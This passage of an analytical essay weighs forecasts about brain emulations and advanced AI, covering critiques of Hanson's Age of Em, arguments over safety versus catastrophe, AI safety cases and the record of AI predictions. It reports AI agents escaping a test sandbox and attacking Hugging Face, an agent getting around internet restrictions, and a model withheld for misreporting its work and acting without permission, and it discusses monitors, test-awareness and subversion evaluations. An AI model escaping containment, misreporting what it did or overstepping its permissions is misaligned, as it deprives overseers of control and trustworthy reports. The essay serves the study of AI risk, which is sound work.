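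Caplan also accused Hanson of secretly assuming that ems are as human as anyone else. Caplan wrote that if Hanson were really neutral about this, half of the book would have been about the lives of biological people during the age of em, but only about 2% was. This complaint is partly about values, and it does not refute a forecast of what most workers would do, since almost all of them would be ems.

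The two also disagreed about whether ems would let people live and keep their property. Hanson offered a "reasonable hope" that they would, because the same laws would protect the property of ems and humans. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that ems running at high speed would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing people's property, the chance in one human year would be about 40%. Hanson answered that he had never promised safety beyond the year or two that he expected the age of em to last.

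Caplan's arithmetic is right for about a hundred generations if the risk in each generation is independent. The result is very different if the uncertainty is about what em society is like. Suppose there is a 5% chance that em society has a 10% chance of robbing people in each generation, and a 95% chance that it would never rob them. The risk in the first generation is again 0.5%, but the risk over a hundred generations is only about 5%. Neither man had evidence about which assumption is more accurate. Still, Caplan showed that a society that seems stable to its members might last only months in human time.

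### Whether ems would stay human

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that Hanson's future was too familiar, with inhabitants who stayed fundamentally human however strange their world became. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he compared it to science fiction in which human pilots still fly the fighters because audiences want to see people, not drones.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander had accepted nearly all of the book's main claims. Hanson claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next huge social change, but less on how likely that was. Limiting the forecast this way is fair, but it makes the forecast much less useful if something else arrives first. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, lists emulation as only one of several routes to machine intelligence. The philosopher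 Bradford Saad compares the modest progress in brain emulation with that of the companies building AI from neural networks, and suggests that detailed emulations of human brains may not be feasible for decades (Saad 2025).

But the objection also applies within Hanson's scenario. If ems think a thousand times faster than people, a year or two would give em neuroscientists at least a thousand years to learn how to edit minds. An em that needs no leisure, or enjoys whatever work its employer gives it, would have an advantage wherever wages barely cover running costs. The low wages Hanson predicts would therefore create a strong incentive to edit ems, which would undermine his assumption that they stay much as they were.

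He can answer that brains are too tangled for anyone to edit well. The same claim makes emulation seem feasible in the roadmap, where engineers copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. Later research casts some doubt on the claim. Zanichelli and colleagues think that faithful emulation will require experiments in which researchers switch individual neurons on or off and measure how the rest of the brain responds. People who had learned enough from such experiments to build an emulation would also know something about changing one. But knowing how a neuron responds to its neighbours is far from knowing how to make a person enjoy a particular job.

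Standard economics usually takes people's preferences as given, so it can predict how workers with familiar preferences will respond to a wage of $1 an hour, but not which preferences employers will be able to install in ems. Hanson's theories are most reliable for the first ems, who have just come from human lives, and less reliable for each later generation that employers select or edit.

### Copies that act as one

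Carl Shulman started from almost the same premises and predicted a different society. In the abstract of *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he accepts that emulations could replace human workers in almost every job and that copying them would be cheap. He argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. His talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) compares them to social insects.

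Hanson's arithmetic gives one reason to expect this. An em that works eight hours a day needs three hours of computing for each hour of work. If an employer starts every shift with a saved copy of a rested worker and deletes the copy afterwards, each hour of work takes only one hour of computing. When wages are close to running costs, that difference is decisive, at least in jobs where workers don't need to remember earlier shifts. Hanson also expected many short-lived copies. But a copy that objects to deletion might resist or cheat, so the method works best with people who care more about their group of copies than about any single member. In a LessWrong entry, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala explain that owners could preserve and duplicate individuals with useful traits. Employers would therefore need to find only one person with the right loyalties, though such people might be very rare.

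Shulman argued that superorganisms might override human values because their members would coordinate so well, but that the same ability might help the world solve problems that need global cooperation. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson read the argument as support for the idea that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world, an idea he had disputed with Yudkowsky. He thinks large-scale coordination is much harder than the argument implies.

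Copies of one person do not automatically have the same interests. If the original wants to go on living, each copy will want its own survival, and a thousand copies may compete for the same hardware. Ants and bees cooperate because natural selection acted on their colonies for millions of years. Shulman's argument depends on selection by employers producing similar cooperation very quickly. This is more plausible for emulations than for people because emulations are easy to copy, but neither the economics of firms nor the biology of insects shows how large such a group could become before its members began to quarrel.

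Anna Salamon presented joint work with Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which argues that emulation is not a stable end state, though it might help people build safe AI. Fast-thinking ems could do AI research, and AI that didn't emulate a human mind might soon be cheaper than ems. This is compatible with Hanson's forecast of a short age of em. They disagree over whether the social details of such a brief period matter much compared with what the ems build.

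### The security of a computer

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) looked for features of the technology that might make it catastrophic. They concluded that much depends on the order of discoveries. Emulation looks safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. It may also be safer if people can scan brains before they fully understand them, though Eckersley and Sandberg are less sure of this.

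They also give great weight to whether people can keep computers secure. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise international politics if attackers can easily steal it. Publishing the methods and code would make emulation safer if computers are secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively expect that people can make computers secure enough, so they favour open research.

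Hanson's wage argument also depends on computer security, although a reader could check every step of it without noticing this. He assumes that running a copy costs money and that its wages go to whoever has a right to them. If thieves can take over a data centre, they pay nothing for the hardware. If they can steal the file that contains an em, they can put a skilled engineer to work without asking her, and she cannot call the police. Economic theory seldom mentions this kind of theft, because nobody can copy a human employee.

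### What similar premises leave open

These forecasts are partly compatible. A superorganism could pay the going rate for hardware, and one with good security could live peacefully among others. But Hanson's forecast would lead a government to worry about how people will live without wages, Shulman's about the loyalty of copies, and Eckersley and Sandberg's about the theft of computing time. All three start from software that can do human work and that anyone with hardware can copy.

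They differ because that premise doesn't determine which theory applies. Hanson chose labour economics, which treats each worker as a separate person with her own interests. Shulman chose natural selection and applied it to groups. Eckersley and Sandberg started with contests between attackers and defenders. Each theory has succeeded on its usual subject, so forecasters can't choose between them by following Hanson's rule of relying on established theories. They have to judge which features of human life copying would leave intact, and no established theory covers that. Being able to copy, delete and edit people changes what counts as a worker, a death or a theft, and the usual theories depend on the ordinary meanings of those terms. This makes the forecast harder than it seemed when forecasters thought they could keep human psychology and change only the technology.

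Conclusions that hold under several of the theories are more credible. Cheap copying would push the price of labour towards the cost of hardware whether the copies are friends, slaves or parts of a superorganism, provided that people can buy hardware and nobody controls the supply of copies. The prediction that most biological people could no longer live on wages is almost as robust. Hanson's descriptions of ems' friendships and leisure require many more assumptions about who gets copied, what employers can edit and how long the era lasts. Agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks because Hanson attended the 2007 workshop and Sandberg co-wrote both the roadmap and the paper on security.

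## Must forecasts of safety and of catastrophe meet the same standard?

Some forecasts about emulations were reassuring, such as Hanson's "reasonable hope" that ems would let people keep their property. That hope rested on an informal argument, as many predictions of disaster do. A reader who checks every step of a frightening argument may accept a comforting one without checking it, and a committed pessimist may do the opposite. The parity argument is meant to hold both kinds of forecast to the same standard.

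### The parity argument

It has four premises:

1. A long informal chain of argument gives little support to its conclusion unless people have some way to catch errors in the steps.
2. The case that self-improving AI would be disastrous is a chain of this kind.
3. The case that it would be safe, or that a particular plan would make it safe, is also a chain of this kind.
4. A chain is no more reliable for having a welcome conclusion, or an alarming one.

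If all four premises are true, neither case gives much support to its conclusion. People dispute premises 2 and 3. Yudkowsky said his key predictions were simple, and an optimist could say the same of the claim that nobody will manage to build such a machine this century.

The argument removes one kind of support from forecasts of both safety and disaster. It doesn't imply that the two are equally likely, because a forecaster may have other evidence. But she can't justify 99% confidence in a good outcome just by finding flaws in the case for disaster, or 99% confidence in disaster just by finding a flaw in every safety plan.

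In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) applied the standard to the pessimists. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the institute's central fear, so he put one together himself. In his reconstruction, if someone builds an advanced AI without a provably friendly design, its abilities will probably increase rapidly, and it will probably become one of the many kinds of superhuman AI that wouldn't keep people happy or even keep them around. He thought this argument made sense for anyone who accepted its premises, but he didn't accept them.

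In the LessWrong discussion of his post, one commenter offered a chain of reasoning that led to the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AI without it would endlessly miss exchanges with people that benefit both sides. Another reader added the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade.

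Others replied that this principle covers only the choice between trading with a partner and ignoring him, and that an AI could also take his resources. Suppose the land and energy that keep one person alive would let the AI produce 100 units of whatever it wants, and that the person would produce 5 units for it in trade. The AI would gain 5 units by trading with him and none by ignoring him, but 100 by taking his land and energy. Another critic compared the empathy argument to a detective who picks a name at random from the phone book and then points out that the man has no alibi.

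These replies show only that the gains from trade don't guarantee safety. For an AI to take the land, it would also have to want what the land provides, have no scruples, and be able to take it with little effort. The joke about the detective applies equally to someone who picks one vivid disaster and points out that nobody has ruled it out.

### Karnofsky's objection to friendly AI

In 2012 Karnofsky applied the standard to a safety plan, "Friendliness theory". He imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AI's utility function was friendly, considered the argument airtight, and had it checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. He estimated that if the institute then switched the AI on, there would be an over 90% chance of an outcome about as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring.

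Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, on cryptography, where even after decades of practice researchers would prove a scheme secure and someone would later find a mistake in the proof or in the formal definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought the danger was greater with AI. The utility function might fail to capture the values the programmers intended, or it might capture them perfectly and the values themselves might be catastrophic. The AI's model of the world might also have a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed its surroundings a great deal. He described switching on such an AI as "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", and his more general intuition was that complex plans usually fail when people have no feedback to correct them.

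A figure of over 90% requires it to be very likely that the argument has a flaw and that the flaw leads to catastrophe. Even if the argument had a 95% chance of containing a flaw, and a flaw had a 95% chance of leading to catastrophe, the combined probability would be only just above 90%. The history of cryptography supports expecting a flaw, though perhaps not at 95% after so much checking. To argue that a flaw would lead to catastrophe, Karnofsky relied on the institute's own view that even a small error would probably be fatal. His objection is therefore a strong one against the institute, because anyone who accepts its premises about how easily things go wrong should also distrust its plan. But it is weaker as a forecast for everyone else, since a reader who rejects those premises has little reason to accept the 90%.

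He also claimed that a "tool", like the route planner he had described to Tallinn, would be far safer than an AI that acts for itself. He reasoned that practically all existing software can run in this way. He also thought, without high confidence, that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them, which a program can do without carrying any of them out. This is also an informal argument about machines that nobody has built. But people could examine a tool's suggestions before acting on them, which would give them some of the feedback that the friendly AI in his example lacked.

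### Near misses

A game developer who posted on LessWrong, Dmytry (2012), in *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, argued that an AI which narrowly misses friendliness may be worse than one whose makers never tried. ("FAI" is short for friendly AI.) If an AI's only goal is to help people, a fault in that goal leaves it with the sole aim of doing something else to them. He imagined an AI that loves humanity but decides, through reasoning too long for its makers to follow, that humanity is like a sick old dog and should be put down, so it releases a virus that makes everyone blissfully happy until they die. An AI with no special interest in people might leave them alone. He compared the search for a friendly design to crossing a minefield with a detector that works by hitting the ground.

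To make an indifferent AI look less dangerous, he listed what would have to be true for it to wipe people out. Its self-improvement must not wreck it early on, for example by leading it to reward itself for nothing. It must have no reason to prefer keeping complex things that it could never restore. It must also want resources immediately, and refuse to give up even a small fraction of them or wait a little to keep people alive. He added that evolution, the one process known to have produced general intelligence, had no trace of friendliness, yet it produced a species that signs treaties to protect whales.

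Commenters objected that this was a single case, and a biased one, because people are bound to find their own values reasonable. One pointed out that evolution did favour some friendliness among social primates. Another argued that almost any AI with a goal would need resources, and that people are made of resources and are close at hand. Dmytry answered that this assumed the goal had no natural end and that more matter would help achieve it. An AI whose goal was to understand the laws of physics, he argued, might finish before it used anyone for resources.

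He was right to ask for those assumptions, but his own fears depend on the sort of reasoning he distrusted. He warned that people are "easily swayed by movie plot scenarios", which need many things to be true at once. The bliss virus scenario is one of these, because the AI has to care about people, reach a bizarre conclusion about what is good for them, evade every safeguard and make a virus that works. He listed conditions for the disaster he doubted but described vivid routes to the one he feared. This would make the first disaster look unlikely and the second likely, whatever the facts were.

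He also suggested that attempts at friendly AI may reliably destroy the civilisations that make them, which would explain why astronomers see no sign of anyone else in the galaxy. He offered other explanations too, including civilisations that die out before they build any AI and AIs that prefer to stay at home. The lack of signs fits all of these explanations, so it is little evidence for the one he favours.

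A commenter summed up his case by saying that designs close to friendly can be much worse than ones that simply kill people, and that human error makes it almost certain that an attempt at friendly AI will produce one or the other. He concluded it isn't obvious that working towards friendly AI helps. Most of the objections don't refute a conclusion this modest. But one reader still thought people were far too incompetent to get close to friendliness, which would make near misses rare, and another thought all of the examples sounded better than dying.

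Nobody could settle whether an attempt at friendly AI was worth making, because the answer depends partly on the probability of a near miss, and nobody had evidence for that probability. Suppose that a good outcome is worth 1 and extinction 0, and that an indifferent AI always causes extinction. If an attempt at friendliness has a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of a near miss, and otherwise ends in extinction, it is worth making unless a near miss is worse than −2. If the chance of a near miss is instead 40%, with the same chance of success, the attempt is worth making unless a near miss is worse than −0.25.

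The institute's own director, Muehlhauser, agreed that this was an open question. MIRI (2014), the renamed Singularity Institute, published a strategy discussion between him, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Muehlhauser wanted to know how many of the AIs that lie close to friendly ones are "worse-than-paperclipping", meaning that their effects would be worse than turning everyone into paperclips. He said he expected to find out from trying to build the systems, not "from a philosopher's chair".

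### Reasons to demand more of safety

How likely AI is to be safe depends both on how many possible goals are good for people and on how well developers can steer AI toward those goals. People who hold forecasts of safety to a higher standard than forecasts of catastrophe often rely on the counting argument. They argue that because only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good for people, predicting safety takes much more exact reasoning. But runways cover a tiny part of the ground below an airliner, and passengers confidently expect to land on one because they know about pilots, instruments and the record of past flights. A forecaster who predicts catastrophe likewise needs to know something about how developers steer AI.

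In the MIRI discussion, Amodei suggested that an AI's safety might be correlated with its working at all, because an AI with a badly mistaken picture of the world would probably fail before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary for safety but not sufficient. An AI that believed things fall upwards would keep making wrong predictions, so it would either correct itself or fail. But an AI with a bad goal can predict everything correctly, and its experience would give it no evidence that the goal was bad.

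Yudkowsky's point identifies a real difference between skill and safety. Safe, working AIs are a subset of working AIs, so there can't be more of them. But safe designs might make up 1% or 99% of the working designs that developers are likely to produce, and his point doesn't help to choose between these figures. It gives engineers a reason to specify goals exactly, since ordinary failures won't correct errors in them, but anyone who forecasts disaster still has to explain why the engineers will fail.

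Another argument for unequal standards is that whoever risks an irreversible loss bears the burden of proof. Karnofsky appealed to something like this when he wrote that, according to conventional wisdom, people must not let a computer act in the world until they are very sure it will be helpful. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI took a similar position when it wrote that people should not pursue AI that improves itself without human direction "unless and until it can be done safely".

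A burden of proof is a rule about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, and it doesn't change how probable an outcome is. A jury that acquits for lack of evidence hasn't found that the defendant is innocent, and it may think he probably did it. Similarly, a regulator can refuse permission for an AI that will probably be harmless. The rule is harder to apply than it sounds because people may disagree about who is taking the risk. If Dmytry is right about near misses, a group that sets out to build a friendly AI has as much to prove as any other developer. A government that delays a safe and useful AI also does harm, although a delay, unlike extinction, is reversible.

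The last argument is that a designer has to get every step right, while a critic has to find only one mistake. A design whose parts must all work is as fragile as a long chain of argument, and one bad part is enough to show that the designer hasn't *proved* the system safe. But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on several steps, because the mistake must go unrepaired, cause harm, and cause more harm than people can contain.

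Designers can also build systems so that a single mistake isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm or alert the staff. Extra layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. Like arguments that share a premise, they may fail together, since an AI clever enough to defeat one might defeat them all. After its agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing (confining a model to a sealed-off computer environment) alone.

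### Believing and acting

Each of these arguments has some force, mostly as advice about what to do. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would certainly prevent a disaster that costs 100. It is worth taking if the probability of the disaster is above 1%. Someone who is 97% confident that the disaster won't happen should therefore still take the precaution. Her decision doesn't show which forecast is correct. Others could wrongly infer that she expects the disaster because she took the precaution, or that she opposes the precaution because she called the disaster unlikely.

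The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevents only half of such disasters, their probability has to be above 2%, and if it prevents a tenth, above 10%. A precaution can also create a new danger, which was the complaint against friendly AI. If it adds one percentage point of risk, it has to remove more than two points elsewhere to be worth its cost.

Developers can sometimes decide to withhold a model without taking any view on catastrophe. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision a normal part of business, because the model wouldn't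 have been good for users.

One objection to acting on low probabilities of catastrophe is that any frightening story would then justify action. If a disaster would be a trillion times as bad as the burden of the precaution, a probability of one in a trillion is enough to justify the precaution, and no one can show that a coherent story is less likely than that. Some supporters of the Singularity Institute argued that "even an infinitesimal chance" that it was right would justify a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that the institute's prominent representatives seemed to reject it too. Dmytry cited the war on terror as a case in which frightened people felt they had to do *something* and spent money that could have saved far more lives elsewhere.

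One reply is that an argument from a tiny probability can usually be matched by an opposing one. If a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the world, it may also have a one-in-a-trillion chance of funding a near miss. Nobody can tell which chance is larger, so neither is a reason to act. A probability of a few percent is different, because people can at least argue about whether it should be 1% or 10% and look for evidence.

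Another reply is that paying for many precautions can be worthwhile. If a precaution costs 1 and a disaster costs 100, a hundred precautions cost as much as one disaster. If each prevents a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening, together they prevent two disasters on average and save 200. If the true chances are 0.1%, they save only 10. The objection is therefore strongest when fear has inflated the probabilities, which can easily happen when someone describes a danger in detail. This is a reason to be as strict about an estimate of 2% as about any other forecast, even though a 2% chance is enough to justify the precaution.

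These replies refute the appeal to infinitesimal chances, but not the ordinary case for precaution. In practice, someone still has to decide whether the evidence puts the risk above or below the threshold, and a developer in a hurry may not judge this well.

### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries have long had to deal with this problem. One of their methods is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how this method might apply to the most advanced AI. A safety case is still a verbal argument, but its authors must be able to defend it and must support its individual claims with evidence. Because the standard is acceptable safety, they don't have to show that the risk is zero.

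OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* appeared on 28 September 2026, shortly after the company paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got around its internet restrictions. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

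Much of the proposal concerns evidence that a reader couldn't get by thinking about AI. The measures in this table come from the summaries by thezvi and by The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

| Claim a developer needs to support | Evidence or test |
|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | People and AI agents review the training data; developers analyse earlier runs and adjust the graders to penalise cheating |
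| Good behaviour in tests is genuine | Developers track how often a model recognises a test, set levels at which this blocks progress, and run worst-case stress tests |
| The model cannot get out | Developers use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach |
| Staff would notice misbehaviour | A live monitor looks for misaligned actions, and write-once storage keeps anyone from altering the records |

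Under the proposal, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Staff would also write down dissents, including "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how.

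Giving each reviewer a separate veto makes it easier, by design, to stop a run than to approve one. Suppose each of three reviewers independently spots a serious flaw half the time and wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs. Together they would stop 88% of the flawed runs and 27% of the sound ones. That tradeoff is reasonable if a flawed run could do far more damage than a delay. Under this system, a reviewer can veto a run without expecting a disaster.

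Test results provide evidence that informal arguments lack, but Yudkowsky described a limit to them in the MIRI discussion. If a thousand independent draws from a barrel had all gone well, he would trust the next one to have less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. (By the same reasoning, claiming a chance below one in a million would take about a million draws.) This holds only if the next draw comes from the same barrel, and he didn't think an AI that had become far more capable would count as the same barrel.

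His example was an AI whose real goal is to produce smiles. It has made people happy 10,000 times in a row because it had no other way to get smiles. Once it can make smiling faces directly, it stops making people happy. Amodei and Steinhardt found such an AI hard to believe in, because it would have to understand people very well and yet have an absurdly crude goal. Steinhardt added that the world keeps changing, so a system that couldn't cope with change would have failed long before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky answered that this AI copes with change and knows the difference between happiness and a smile, but its programmers have misunderstood it.

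OpenAI's plan to track whether models recognise a test addresses part of this worry, since if a model behaves well only when it notices a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. The plan can't address abilities that no model has yet had. thezvi thought the full list would leave developers far ahead of where they were, but doubted that it would add up to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He was also uneasy about relying on a list of risks, because developers might not think of them all.

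The main strength of such a document is that its claim is much narrower than "AI will be safe". The Indian Express notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens when people use the model. Arguing that one constantly monitored run in one sandbox won't do serious harm takes far fewer steps than arguing about the long-term future, and the developer can find out within weeks whether some of those steps were wrong. By 18 November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before it was released to the public. It also said that it now trained frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models try to break out.

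A developer that writes its own safety case may overlook the case's weak points. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will test four claims about subversion (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions): that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

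Pessimists and optimists can both learn from those tests. One clear case of attempted subversion would refute the third claim, and a long, competent search that found none would be evidence for it, though only for the models that Apollo examined. Apollo will have only six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. thezvi welcomed the arrangement but thought it fell short of Altman's earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

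OpenAI's leaders have since proposed extending the burden of proof to the whole industry. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes their plan, under which developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed level of capability. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. The company's chief scientist admits that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

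## How verbal predictions about AI have fared

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so many of their predictions are now old enough to check. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can't be checked yet, but they rely on the same kind of reasoning and often come from the same people.

### What a fair test needs

To test a forecast fairly, people have to settle exactly what it claims, when it should come true, what a rival forecaster expects instead, and how to score the two, all before they know the outcome. A forecaster who gave no date can say that a wrong prediction just hasn't come true yet, and one who has no rival can take credit for predicting what everyone expected.

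Many arguments about AI never state a precise claim. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) mentions a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which nobody can score without first working out what an Omega point is. It also discusses the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because of the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem about sentences that formal systems can't prove. Lucas specified no limit on what a machine could do, so no achievement by a machine could prove him wrong.

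Armstrong and colleagues suggest extracting a testable claim from such arguments, which in Lucas's case is that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. This works for claims about the future but is risky for claims about the past. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could behave exactly like someone who understands Chinese and still understand nothing. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues extracted a prediction from the intuitions behind his argument, that AI built from logic and labelled symbols would not succeed, and counted it as correct. But most researchers had moved away from that approach long before then, and Searle's own argument allowed a program to match people at everything.

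Rival forecasts are hard to find because people who disagree about the eventual outcome of AI often expect similar events before it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does, was willing to bet that the economy would first grow fast for several years. But the terms were awkward, as Christiano explained in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), because Yudkowsky could win only once growth had jumped very suddenly or the end of the world looked close. Christiano would then be paying him just before the money became useless.

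### Ninety-five predicted dates

Predictions of when AI will arrive are the easiest to score. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave an arrival date. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Over a third of the predictions fell in that range, regardless of when they were made. Even excluding dates beyond 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years, and they did not converge over time. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the idea, popular as a joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

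They also reported that experts did no better than anyone else, and people have often repeated this finding, but it came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, for example. Some people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

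| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although the data are sparse. The table doesn't show which group was right. The pattern may arise partly because optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts suspects this, and also that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Overall, it guesses that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

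Research on expert judgment gives reason to expect experts to predict AI badly. Armstrong and colleagues cite the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that the quality of experts' judgment depends mostly on the task. Experts do well when they face the same problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the arrival of AI thirty years ahead makes such a prediction perhaps once or twice in a career, and may not learn whether it was right before retiring.

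### The insiders and the outsider

In 1955, four scientists proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Progress on all of these took far longer.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that a careful reader at the time should still have trusted the proposal. Those who wrote it included Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory, and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer. They broke the problem into parts, suggested simple models for some, and pointed to earlier successes. Computers were already doing calculations that only very able people could do, and nobody had reason to suspect that understanding ordinary English sentences would be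 so much harder.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, had none of these qualifications. In 1965 he wrote a combative paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, comparing the field to alchemy. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. His reasons were that people use context to resolve ambiguous sentences and recognise objects through processes they aren't aware of, and he thought the programs of the time had nothing comparable. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions astoundingly prescient and judge that he was often right for the right reasons.

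His biggest mistake was to treat the difficulties he had described well as a limit on what computers could do. He wrote that this limit might be near, and that nothing could be done at the time to work directly towards building intelligent machines. By 2014 digital computers had beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and language models have since become good at the ambiguous sentences he thought would defeat computers. His argument reliably explained why existing methods would stall, but he could not use it to predict what methods people would invent later.

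The comparison gives little hope of picking out good arguments in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that in 1965 there was little reason to believe Dreyfus over the experts, and that believing outsiders in general would also have been a mistake. They think the computer scientists should still have given him some chance of being right and watched whether the cycle he described repeated itself.

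Armstrong and colleagues also checked the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 for the year 2009. They split these into 172 statements, counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, and asked nine volunteers to judge as many as they could. The volunteers rated 42% of the statements they assessed as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. The researchers found this impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. In reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). Most of his successes came from extending trends in computing, so they support extrapolation more than verbal argument.

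### Experts with one big idea

The largest study of expert forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), covers tens of thousands of political predictions by 284 experts. Experts who explained most events with one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, were less accurate than those who drew on several, whom he called foxes. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialism, and they tended to be more confident than foxes.

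The argument that self-improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion and the view that AI will follow the pattern of every earlier technology are both big ideas of this kind. Tetlock's finding is a reason to trust both less when their supporters apply them to everything. Still, his experts predicted events such as elections and wars, which happen often enough for a forecaster to learn from several perspectives. A cautious forecaster who relies on how similar events usually turn out will be wrong when something unusual happens.

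In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Tetlock, asked superforecasters and specialists to predict, among other things, how AI would do on four benchmarks. In 2025 it compared the forecasts with the results and found that the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups had expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters did worse despite having the best general forecasting records. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on a later panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

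### The olympiad bet

One of the four benchmarks was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on the same contest, and their bet comes close to meeting all four conditions for a fair test. They bet on whether, by the 2025 contest, an AI built beforehand could win a gold medal under roughly the conditions that students face. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

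They also knew in advance how strongly the result would favour either of them. Yudkowsky had assigned a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so if it happened, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, the amount of evidence that doubles the odds in favour of one forecaster. If it didn't happen, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for that outcome were close, at 92% for Christiano and 84% for Yudkowsky.

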